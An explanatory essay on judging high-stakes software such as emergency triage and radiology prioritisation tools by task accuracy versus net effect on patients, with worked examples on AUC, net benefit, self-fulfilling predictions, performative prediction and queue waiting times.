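# Judging High-Stakes Software by Its Effects or by Its Task Accuracy

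## The two standards: task accuracy and net effect

Hospitals, courts and welfare offices use software to help decide which patients doctors see first, which defendants judges detain before trial and who receives payments. People can judge this software by its task accuracy or by its net effect. Task accuracy is how often the software's outputs match the answers that count as correct for its task. Net effect is the difference between what happens to everyone affected when an institution uses the software and what would have happened without it. Developers, buyers and regulators have relied mostly on accuracy. Medical researchers have argued since at least the early 1990s that measuring accuracy is no substitute for measuring effects, and some computer scientists now argue the same about AI.

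Emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency to decide whom staff see first and where, shows how the two standards can differ. In 94% of emergency departments in the United States, nurses triage with the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four questions for the nurse to answer in order. The first is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now, which means level 1. The second is whether the situation is high-risk or the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress, which means level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, such as blood tests, imaging or intravenous fluids. Patients who need none are level 5, those who need one are level 4, and those who need more than one are level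 3. Last, the nurse checks whether the vital signs are bad enough to reconsider the rating.

A triage tool usually predicts something a little different from what triage is meant to assess. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) evaluated TriageGO, which estimates the probabilities of three later events (critical care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission) and converts them into a recommended triage level that the nurse may overrule. But triage "is not intended to predict patient outcomes", according to *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine*. A patient with a severe allergic reaction or very low blood sugar belongs in level 1 but may well go home the same day. A model trained only on admissions and intensive care could give that patient a low priority and still score well against its target.

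So there are two questions to ask of the tool. Does it rate patients correctly? And do patients fare better because it is there?

### Measuring accuracy

Any measure of accuracy needs an answer key. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, built one for ordinary nurse triage, with no AI involved. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses drew up lists of events that mark a patient as critically ill, among them mechanical ventilation, certain emergency drugs and death in the department. A program then compared those lists with the records of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian hospitals. A rating of level 1 or 2 counted as flagging the patient. Scaled down to 1,000 patients and rounded, the results come to this:

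| | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated level 1 or 2 | 20 | 161 | 181 |
| Rated level 3, 4 or 5 | 10 | 809 | 819 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the ratings flag (20 of 30, or about 66%). Specificity is the share of non-cases left unflagged (809 of 970, or about 83%). Analysts report both because overall accuracy misleads when true cases are rare. The nurses were right about 829 of 1,000 patients, while a rule that put everybody in level 3 would be right about 970 but miss all 30 who were critically ill.

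The ten missed patients also differed from one another, but sensitivity counts each as one miss. Among patients whom nurses placed in level 3 and who then received a listed emergency drug, half of the misses involved concentrated sugar solution, a treatment for low blood sugar. Other missed patients had septic shock and needed a ventilator.

Software generally produces a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it flags a patient. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. If each of the 30 critically ill patients is paired with each of the 970 others, making 29,100 pairs, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the critically ill patient has the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is a separate property. If the software is well calibrated,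 about 10 in 100 patients to whom it gives a 10% risk will turn out to be critically ill.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show that a model can score well on these measures without being useful in practice. Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with an AUC of 0.91. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91 because the ranking of patients would not change, but a surgeon who followed the model would withhold advanced surgery from women at extremely high risk. They argue that no AUC value makes a model useful, and that even good discrimination and calibration together do not show that anyone should use it.

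They recommend adding a measure that weighs the two kinds of error by how much harm each does. A threshold of 10%, for instance, means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. In the triage table, if catching a critically ill patient is worth nine false alarms, the ratings' net benefit is 20 minus 161/9, or about 2 patients per 1,000. If it is worth nineteen, the net benefit is between 11 and 12. The result depends heavily on this weight, which no accuracy study can settle. The calculation also assumes that a flag leads to the right care, which has to be checked by observation.

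### What net effect compares

Y(1) is what happens to a person if the emergency department uses the tool, and Y(0) is what happens to the same person if it does not. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and the net effect is the sum of these differences over everyone affected. When a patient comes in with chest pain, the department either uses the tool or does not, so the hospital can observe Y(1) or Y(0) for that patient but never both. Every study of effects therefore needs a stand-in for the missing outcome, such as other patients, other hospitals, or the same hospital a year earlier. Much of the argument over any result is about how good the stand-in is. Accuracy studies do not have this problem, because the output and the answer key both exist for each case.

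"Everyone affected" includes the people the software rates, the patients who wait longer because someone else moved up, the nurses whose work changes, and whoever pays. Adding up the effects can also hide who gains and who loses. Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients. Undertriage means a rating less urgent than the patient's condition warranted. A tool could improve the total effect while leaving that gap unchanged or widening it.

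What a study measures also matters. Death, injury, detention and cost are outcome measures. Waiting time and the quality of a clinician's notes are process measures, which describe how the work goes and matter to the net effect mostly through their effect on outcomes. Since there is no agreed way to convert deaths into dollars, a net effect in practice is often a short list of differences rather than one number.

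### From output to outcome

Suppose a tool flagged 25 of the 30 critically ill patients instead of 20. The five additional patients would benefit only if nurses responded to the flags, the department had the capacity to act on them, and earlier care made a difference to the illness. To use invented figures, nurses might accept four of the five new flags, beds might be free for three of those four patients, and earlier treatment might change the course of the illness for one. Sensitivity would have risen by 17 percentage points and one patient in a thousand would be better off, before counting the effects on people who waited longer as a result.

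How people respond to the software's output is the hardest part to predict. A nurse who reads a recommended triage level has to decide whether to believe it, as does a member of the public who reads a chatbot's advice about a headache. Colleagues may also press the nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is crowded, a practice the Emergency Nurses Association describes as "dangerous but not uncommon."

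Local rules determine what happens after a patient is rated. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester triage scales set a time for each level within which a physician should see the patient, but the Emergency Severity Index does not. According to Levin and colleagues, American emergency departments send the most urgent patients straight to evaluation and often send the least urgent to a fast-track area, while those in the middle tend to wait.

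The net effect also depends on capacity. The nurses' association concedes that some level 2 patients will wait because no bed is free, and it cut wording from the latest edition of its handbook so that nurses would stop rating patients by the number of empty beds. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) uses queueing theory to calculate how much time is saved by software that reorders a queue of medical images. The saving depends on the software's sensitivity and specificity, but also on how common the disease is, how fast patients arrive, how fast radiologists read and how many of them are on site. If there is no queue to reorder, even a perfect classifier saves no time.

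The best direct evidence on how a triage rating affects care comes from Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*. They followed 5,929 patients in the same hospital network who had one of three dangerous conditions, and judged that nurses had undertriaged 37% of them. Undertriaged patients with bleeding around the brain waited 15.2 minutes for a doctor to order a head scan, compared with 12.8 minutes for correctly rated patients. They waited 118.3 minutes for a blood-pressure medication order, compared with 85.0. For a tear in the aorta, the scan order came after 46.1 minutes instead of 37.2, and the medication order after 48.3 instead of 30.7. For the third condition, a major type of heart attack, the differences were under a minute.

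Every department in the study had a standing protocol for the exception. The triage nurse obtained a rapid electrocardiogram, the test that identifies this kind of heart attack, so the order came within about five minutes whatever the rating. Better ratings would have saved these patients almost no time on that test.

The figures for the other two conditions measure time to an order, which is a process measure, and the researchers doubt that a 2.4-minute delay in ordering a head scan matters clinically. Nobody assigned the ratings at random, either. Patients with vague symptoms are easy to underrate at the door and hard to diagnose afterwards, so part of the delay might have occurred even under a correct rating. The analysis adjusted for vital signs and the main complaint, which helps, but a record of the main complaint does not capture everything a doctor sees.

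Results for other people are the easiest to overlook. In radiology, some AI devices move scans with a suspected condition to the front of the reading queue, and critics have asked from the start what happens to patients with other urgent conditions. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates a department that runs several such devices at once. Under some workflow conditions, patients with a condition that a device looks for wait less, but patients with other urgent conditions can wait longer. An analysis limited to the target groups would not show this delay. The result is simulated, but the mechanism requires little more than a shared queue.

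### Sociotechnical systems

Software forms a sociotechnical system with the people, rules, staffing and equipment that turn its output into action. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) traces the term to 1949, when the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on human relations, was working in the British coal industry. The government had just nationalized the mines and was mechanizing them, but productivity was not keeping pace. Men were leaving the pits, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%.

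Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. In a new seam there, the Haighmoor, he found small groups of miners who swapped roles and shifts and largely managed themselves, as miners had done before the machines came. Elsewhere in the pit, mechanization had divided the work into single tasks, with one man assigned to each and supervisors coordinating them. Trist reports high productivity, few accidents and low absenteeism in the Haighmoor. He concluded that performance depended on how well the equipment and the organization of work fit together.

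This evidence is thin. It is a participant's recollection from three decades later, without output figures, and the Haighmoor also used a different mining layout from the rest of the pit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how the men organized themselves. The idea has lasted because it identifies what to evaluate. Trist counted hospitals as inherently socio-technical, and the heart-attack protocol is an example, since a rule about who orders a test achieved what would otherwise have required an accurate rating.

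### A ladder from image quality to social benefit

Radiologists faced the same problem with scanners. Fryback and Thornbury's *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991) arranges the ways of evaluating a scan on six levels. Their scheme covers only imaging, and the right-hand column extends it to a triage tool.

| Level | Imaging | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical quality of the images | Complete and timely data reach the software |
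| 2 | Diagnostic accuracy, sensitivity and specificity | Ratings match the answer key |
| 3 | Change in the referring physician's thinking | The nurse revises a judgment |
| 4 | Change in the plan for managing the patient | The patient goes somewhere else, or sooner |
| 5 | Effect on patient outcomes | The patient recovers better |
| 6 | Costs and benefits to society | Gains outweigh costs across everyone affected |

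Task accuracy falls at level 2, and net effect at levels 5 and 6. Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each lower level is logically necessary, but not sufficient, for success at higher levels. A sharper image helps nobody if it changes no diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis helps little more if it doesn't change treatment. Thornbury (1994), in *Clinical Efficacy of Diagnostic-Imaging*, described how radiologists would have to change their outlook. They had traditionally aimed for the best images and the most accurate diagnoses, while the goal of the larger system around them is effective and efficient treatment.

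The claim that accuracy is not sufficient applies easily to software, but the claim that each step is necessary is less certain. A scan helps mainly through the information it gives, so it has to inform somebody. A triage tool no more accurate than the nurses could still do some good by saving each of them a minute per patient or by prompting a fuller set of vital signs. An evaluator who required success at each level before testing the next would stop at level 2 when the tool failed to beat the nurses, and would miss any such benefit.

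### Current positions

The distinction has come back with general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that perform many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. It attributes this gap to several causes. Developers may have trained a model on the questions in a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers. Multiple-choice formats let a model find the answer by a shortcut. Many benchmarks cover narrow tasks or are out of date, and no tester can foresee every use.

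One study they cite, in a medical setting, found that models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Another found that a model's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how well a person and the model did together. In a third, experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it slowed them by 19% on complex tasks. All of this evidence predates December 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so the particular error rates and slowdowns are probably out of date, but it is still unclear what a newer model's higher score predicts.

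Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, go further and propose a different quantity to measure. They define utility as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal through using the system in a particular setting:

U = C(after) − C(before)

Here C is a set of indicators, such as the quality of decisions or how much a student retains. C(before) can be the person's ability before ever using the system or their current unaided ability, and the choice can change the result. If a student writes better essays with a chatbot but no better ones without it, the second comparison shows a gain. The first shows none if the student is tested without the chatbot after using it.

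Utility in this sense overlaps with net effect, but it concerns people's abilities more than what finally happens to them, so it suits education better than the care of an unconscious patient. Mondal and Bhardwaj would also keep results separate for each group of users, arguing that averages conceal harm. Comparing people with their earlier selves is only a rough substitute for knowing what would have happened without the software, because people also change for other reasons.

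Their evidence is a set of 28 deployment cases, sorted by whether a convenient metric replaced the real goal, a short-term gain was mistaken for a lasting one, or an average hid a group that did badly. Cases collected to illustrate failure cannot show how common failure is. Some of them are also evidence against bad accuracy testing more than against accuracy as a standard. The Epic sepsis model, an alert system for severe infection, missed 67% of sepsis cases in use despite strong internal validation. Testing its accuracy on patients from other hospitals would have exposed that without measuring anyone's outcome.

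### Why accuracy became the default

Accuracy came first for good reasons. It is quick and inexpensive to measure. Once Sax and colleagues had their answer key, a program could apply it to millions of old records without changing any patient's care. The measurement is also repeatable, since anyone with the same cases and the same key should get the same score. Finally, it lets researchers compare models on equal terms, which is why Mondal and Bhardwaj, who criticize benchmarks, still credit them with a central part in the progress of generative AI.

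Effects are harder to measure. In the triage table, three patients in a hundred are critically ill, and a faster rating could change the course of illness for only some of them, so a study of deaths needs a great many patients to tell a real difference from chance. By the time the study is finished, the developer may have replaced the software. The result also depends partly on where the tool is used, since a tool that helps in a department with free beds may do nothing in one without them. Accuracy also makes it easier to assign responsibility, because a developer can answer for how a model ranks patients but has no control over how many nurses are on shift.

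## Why an accurate system can fail to help: results from theory

Some decisions require little more than an accurate prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a person who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work with a person who faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. A good forecast is enough for the first decision, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The second depends on whether rain dances cause rain, which no forecast can establish, however accurate. Most of the theoretical results on accuracy and net effect concern decisions that appear to require only a prediction but also depend on what the chosen action causes.

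### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg and colleagues put the distinction into one equation. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. A change in the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the decision. An umbrella is useful in rain and a nuisance in sunshine, so estimating this term requires a prediction of Y. The remaining term is the value of a change in the outcome multiplied by how much the decision changes it, and estimating it requires causal evidence. For an umbrella, ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero because carrying one doesn't change the rain. A rain dance has no value in itself, so its ∂π/∂X₀ is zero.

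Their example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gets the pain and little of the benefit. The researchers trained a model on the insurance claims of 65,395 patients who had the operation in 2010 and tested it on 32,695 others. Only 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, so the operations looked worthwhile on average. But among the 1% whom the model rated riskiest, about 44% died in that period. The researchers then simulated taking operations from the riskiest tenth of patients and giving them to eligible patients at medium risk. Across the whole programme, this would have avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and freed $158 million for people who would benefit, but it would also have postponed surgery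 for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

A prediction of death is most of what is needed to decide who should get a new hip, because the surgery has little effect on whether the patient is alive a year later. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery might have caused. They also had to consider whether the patients most likely to die had the most to gain, because a prediction of death doesn't measure how much a joint hurts. Visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections did not vary much with predicted risk.

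Triage meets these conditions only in part. The nurse's rating doesn't change a patient's condition on arrival, so if Y is that condition, triage is an umbrella problem. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows the payoff function, and nobody knows what ten minutes' earlier care is worth for each illness. If Y is instead what triage tools usually predict, such as later death or intensive care, then the rating affects Y, as it is meant to.

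### Weighing errors by their consequences

The net benefit that Van Calster and colleagues recommend comes from decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, as *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* recounts. It has become very popular: *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* counts more than 3,400 search results for the term in the medical database PubMed for 2022 alone. For n patients, the net benefit of a tool is

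NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true cases that the tool flags, and FP is the number of non-cases that it flags. The threshold p is the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. The weight p/(1 − p) follows from this definition. When a patient's risk is exactly p, the clinician is indifferent between acting and waiting, so p times the gain from treating a true case equals (1 − p) times the harm from treating a non-case. The harm is therefore p/(1 − p) times the gain. The same reasoning gives the threshold when the relative harms are known. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, so the threshold should be 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

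Here are two invented triage tools, applied to the 1,000 patients of the earlier triage table, 30 of whom are critically ill:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients flagged (of 30) | 27 | 18 |
| Other patients flagged (of 970) | 194 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Net benefit per 1,000, threshold 10% | 5.4 | 15.8 |
| Net benefit per 1,000, threshold 2% | 23.0 | 17.6 |

Tool A has the higher AUC, but at a threshold of 10%, tool B is nearly three times as useful because the harm from A's extra false alarms outweighs the benefit of its nine extra catches. At a threshold of 2%, A is more useful. The two are equally useful when one catch is worth about nineteen false alarms.

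The AUC implicitly weights missed patients against false alarms. For a tool with a single cut-off, it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If 30 of 1,000 patients are critically ill, catching one more of them therefore offsets about 32 more false alarms among the other 970. This ratio depends on how rare critical illness is, so it would change in a hospital with a higher share of critically ill patients, even if everyone's views about false alarms stayed the same.

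The conflict also occurs with real models. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on the method's statistics, describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had an AUC of 0.67 but was somewhat miscalibrated, and the other had an AUC of 0.61. A clinician can't tell from those facts which model to use, but net benefit accounts for both ranking and calibration in a single measure.

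Net benefit still counts every correctly identified case as an equal gain, and it treats who is a case as fixed. If acting on a prediction changes who turns out to be a case, it also changes the outcomes used to score the prediction.

### Accurate predictions that cause harm

Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise giving it to fewer people. The hospital decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most from it.

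*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example. The following figures are invented to illustrate the size of the problem. Half the patients have slow tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with treatment and 65% without. The other half have fast tumours, and 50% of them survive six months with treatment and 30% without.

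| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Survival, all | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Only slow tumours (the model's policy) | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Only fast tumours | 65% | 50% | 57.5% | 0.58 |

Suppose there are 100 patients in each group. Before the model was used, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow tumours (58%) and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast ones (62.5%). The AUC is the average of these two proportions, 0.60. Under the model's policy, 70 of the 100 survivors had slow tumours and 70 of the 100 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUC rose to 0.70. The policy also caused 20 more deaths among the 200 patients, but a hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

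In the last row, the hospital treats just as few people but picks those who respond to treatment. Survival drops by 2.5 points instead of 10, and the same model's AUC is the worst of the three.

In the general result, a model is "self-fulfilling" if its AUC stays the same or rises once clinicians use it, and "harmful" if outcomes for some group get worse. The proof assumes one binary treatment, one binary outcome and one binary patient feature. Before they use the model, clinicians treat everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold, so exactly one of the two groups gets different care. The proof also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same.

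Under these assumptions, the model is sure to be self-fulfilling if treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group. The model is harmful if the new policy takes treatment away from a group that benefited from it, or gives treatment to a group that is hurt by it. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past patients, so a high AUC in validation, even at other hospitals, does not ensure that the resulting policy is good.

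Because only one group's outcomes can change, the gap between the groups either widens or narrows, and the AUC rises or falls with it. Whether a rise is good news depends on what clinicians were doing before:

| What the model predicts, and whom clinicians now treat | Everyone got treatment before | No one got treatment before |
|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; treat those likely to have it | AUC up: harm. AUC down: benefit | AUC up: benefit. AUC down: harm |
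| A bad outcome; treat those at high risk | AUC up: benefit. AUC down: harm | AUC up: harm. AUC down: benefit |

The bottom right cell is the familiar case of prevention. Doctors start giving a drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drug prevents some of those heart attacks. These patients' heart attack rate is now closer to everyone else's, so the model is worse at separating patients who have heart attacks from those who don't, and its AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it even though it had helped patients.

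This makes field tests harder to interpret. In another invented example, 100 patients are going to develop sepsis, an alert flags 60 of them, and early treatment prevents it in 40 of those 60. Of the 60 patients who still develop sepsis, the alert flagged only 20. Its measured sensitivity drops from 60% to 33% because the early treatment worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that poor results for a widely used sepsis model may need to be re-examined for this reason. That would qualify the lesson from the Epic alert, because its low sensitivity in use can't by itself show how much of the shortfall was due to error and how much, if any, was due to prevention.

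A calibration check, by contrast, would expose the problem in the tumour example, because the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival and only 30% survive after the change. More generally, the paper proves that a model well calibrated on past patients stays well calibrated in use only if, for each group, either the treatment didn't change or the treatment has no effect on the predicted outcome. It concludes that a model with good calibration both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

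A model that stays well calibrated after deployment has not helped if the decision is meant to change the outcome it predicts. That conclusion is too strong for umbrella problems, where the decision is not meant to change the predicted outcome. The joint-replacement model, for example, predicts deaths, which surgery hardly affects. It could stay well calibrated after surgeons began to use it and still spare thousands of people a pointless operation, because the benefit is less pain and money saved.

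The theorem shows that harmful self-fulfilling models can exist. To check whether such models require extreme conditions, the researchers calculated results over a range of ordinary-sized treatment effects, keeping only treatments that help on average. They still found harmful cases, some with AUC gains of more than 0.1. These results don't establish how often such cases occur in hospitals, where clinicians seldom treat everyone or no one and don't follow a threshold exactly. The researchers leave these complications to later work. They advise against planning to judge a new model by changes in its AUC, and recommend a trial that gives only some caregivers access to the model.

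In practice, doctors do use prognostic scores, such as the Manchester score in small cell lung cancer, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies a heart-lung support machine to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. People who have had a stem-cell transplant might fall below that threshold. Their survival could then get worse because they no longer get the machine. If the machines later improved enough to help these patients, nobody would find out, because the rule would keep them from getting one.

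### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The tumour model's predictions are one example. If a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads people take, and crime forecasts change where police go, which may deter the crime.

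Standard machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of people and outcomes that results when an institution acts on a model with parameters θ. They then define the performative risk as

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the loss, usually a measure of prediction error. In other words, the performative risk is the model's average error in the world that its own use produces.

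A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that this model's use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

Their simplest example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same idea can be shown with loans, using numbers added here for illustration. Suppose there are two groups of borrowers of equal size, and on neutral terms 70% of one group and 30% of the other would repay. A score above 50 brings better terms, and a score below 50 brings worse ones. Each point above 50 raises the repayment rate by 0.2 percentage points, and each point below 50 lowers it by the same amount.

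A bank that trains a model on the old records gives the groups scores of 70 and 30. Under the resulting terms, 74% and 26% repay. When the bank retrains, the scores move to 74 and 26, and the repayment rates move a little further. Retraining settles at the stable model, where the scores and repayment rates agree at 75 and 25. The "optimal" model, which has the lowest performative risk, gives scores of about 83 and 17, and the groups then repay at about 77% and 23%. These scores are wrong by more than six points, but their average squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because they push repayment rates toward the extremes, where behaviour is easier to predict. Half of all borrowers repay under either model, but the gap between the groups is wider under the optimal one.

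Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model under certain conditions. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex (shaped roughly like a bowl with no flat parts), and a small change in the model must not have an outsized effect on people. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The conditions that guarantee convergence also tend to keep the stable model close to the optimal one. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for a stable model end up at the model with the highest performative risk.

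Retraining also makes the tumour example worse, because it removes the only warning sign. After the hospital stops treating fast tumours, the model's 50% prediction for those patients is visibly wrong, since only 30% survive. If an engineer notices this and retrains the model on recent patients, the new model predicts 70% survival for slow tumours and 30% for fast ones. The hospital goes on treating only slow tumours, and the predictions come true. The model is now stable and well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70, but overall survival is still ten points below where it started.

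Later work supports this conclusion. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape outcomes and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from what happened. It also examines whether such predictions are valuable and connects them to stability, which by itself guarantees little. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), still describes the field's aim as finding models that perform well on the distribution they induce. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes this need for accuracy from the wish to steer events toward a particular outcome. For example, someone who predicts a disease in order to prevent it wants the prediction to turn out wrong.

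The framework can also measure a model's effects, because the loss doesn't have to be prediction error. If ℓ counts deaths, then PR(θ) is the death rate with the model in use, and subtracting the death rate without the model gives its net effect on deaths. But nobody knows D(θ) for a model that nobody has used. The framework also assumes that D(θ) stays fixed, so the same model would have the same effect next year. This excludes cases where nurses gradually learn to ignore an alert or to rely on it.

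### Triage as a queue

In the tumour example, treating one patient does not affect another. But patients in an emergency department wait in a queue, so moving one up moves another down. Researchers at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may market medical software, analysed this effect in radiology in *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*. They note that the same mathematics applies to any software that sorts a queue into flagged and unflagged cases.

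In the simplest version, scans arrive at random at a steady average rate and one radiologist reads them. Without software, the radiologist reads them in order of arrival. The software moves flagged scans to the front of the queue. If a flagged scan arrives while the radiologist is reading an unflagged one, the radiologist stops to read the flagged scan, then returns to the unflagged one.

The load ρ is the share of the radiologist's time that the scans take up. If the average scan takes T minutes to read, the average wait without software is

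W = T × ρ/(1 − ρ)

With 10-minute scans, the wait is 4.3 minutes at 30% load and 40 minutes at 80%. Waits grow this much because a busy radiologist has little spare time to catch up after several scans arrive close together.

If 10% of scans show the disease, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 9 of the 10 diseased scans in every 100 and 9 of the 90 others, or 18 in all. Unflagged scans never delay flagged ones, so flagged scans wait as if they were the only scans in the queue, with a load of 0.8 × 0.18, or 0.144. The same formula gives a wait of 1.7 minutes. Unflagged scans wait T/((1 − 0.144)(1 − 0.8)) − T, which is 48.4 minutes, including interruptions.

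| Average wait in minutes | 80% load | 30% load |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without the tool | 40.0 | 4.3 |
| Flagged scans | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Unflagged scans | 48.4 | 5.1 |
| Patients with the disease | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Patients without it | 43.7 | 4.6 |
| Everyone, with the tool | 40.0 | 4.3 |

With the same accuracy, the tool saves patients with the disease an average of 33.6 minutes at 80% load but only 3.3 minutes at 30% load. The FDA researchers also estimate the effect on health, using a finding that 3.9% of patients with a major stroke end up with less disability for every 15 minutes sooner they are treated. On that basis, the tool would help nearly 9 in 100 stroke patients in the busy department and fewer than 1 in 100 in the quiet one. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the benefit grows in proportion to the time saved and that every minute saved in the reading queue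 is a minute saved before treatment.

The software changes the order in which scans are read but adds no reading time, so the average wait over all patients stays the same. For every 100 scans at 80% load, it takes about 336 minutes of waiting away from the ten patients with the disease and spreads them over the 90 without it. The net effect is therefore 336 times the difference between the value of a minute to a patient with the disease and its value to a patient without it. If the 90 are healthy, this is an excellent trade. A second radiologist would cut the wait to about two minutes for everybody without any software, but would cost money.

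Some patients with the disease also wait longer. The tool misses one in ten of them, and those patients wait 48.4 minutes instead of 40. Lowering the tool's threshold to catch more of them helps only up to a point, because it also puts more false alarms in the priority queue. If the tool flagged every scan, it would have 100% sensitivity but save no time.

A tool's measured benefit depends on what it is compared with. The radiology model compares a tool with a queue in order of arrival, but emergency departments already have nurses who sort patients. Suppose one doctor sees patients in the same kind of queue at 80% load, and the nurses perform as they did in the earlier triage table, flagging 20 of 30 critically ill patients with 161 false alarms. Critically ill patients then wait 17.3 minutes on average. A tool that flagged 25 of the 30, with no more false alarms, would reduce that to 9.6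 minutes. The tool saves 30 minutes compared with order of arrival, but fewer than 8 compared with the nurses. A developer could truthfully advertise either number, although an emergency department is far more complicated than one doctor with one line.

### Patients whose condition no tool looks for

The trade-off looks so good in the radiology example partly because the people who wait longer have nothing urgent wrong with them. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, published by FDA researchers in 2025, drops that assumption. It simulates a queue of brain scans from patients with a blocked large artery, patients with one of two kinds of bleeding, and patients with neither. Its accuracy figures, sensitivities and specificities between 91% and 94%, are averages for devices that the FDA had cleared.

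Using one tool, which looked for blocked arteries, saved time for patients who had them but delayed patients with a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed beneath the brain's outer covering. The saving per patient was always larger than the delay. The delay was under about 15 minutes at the tool's best threshold but grew to around 50 minutes at a very low one. Adding a second tool for subdural haemorrhage helped those patients and only slightly reduced the time saved for patients with blocked arteries.

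The researchers then added patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed in the space around the brain. They had ranked this condition as more urgent than a subdural haemorrhage, but no tool in the simulation was designed to detect it. The two tools still saved nearly as much time for patients with the conditions they detected, but patients with subarachnoid bleeds waited much longer. Ranking the flagged conditions by urgency did not change that wait, because these patients were at the back of the queue either way.

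The subdural tool also examined scans from subarachnoid patients, and it mistakenly flagged more of these scans when the researchers lowered its threshold. With enough false alarms, the delay for subarachnoid patients became a reduction in waiting time, while subdural patients lost part of their own reduction. The less specific tool was therefore better for some of the sickest people in this queue, but an accuracy test would record only the loss of specificity.

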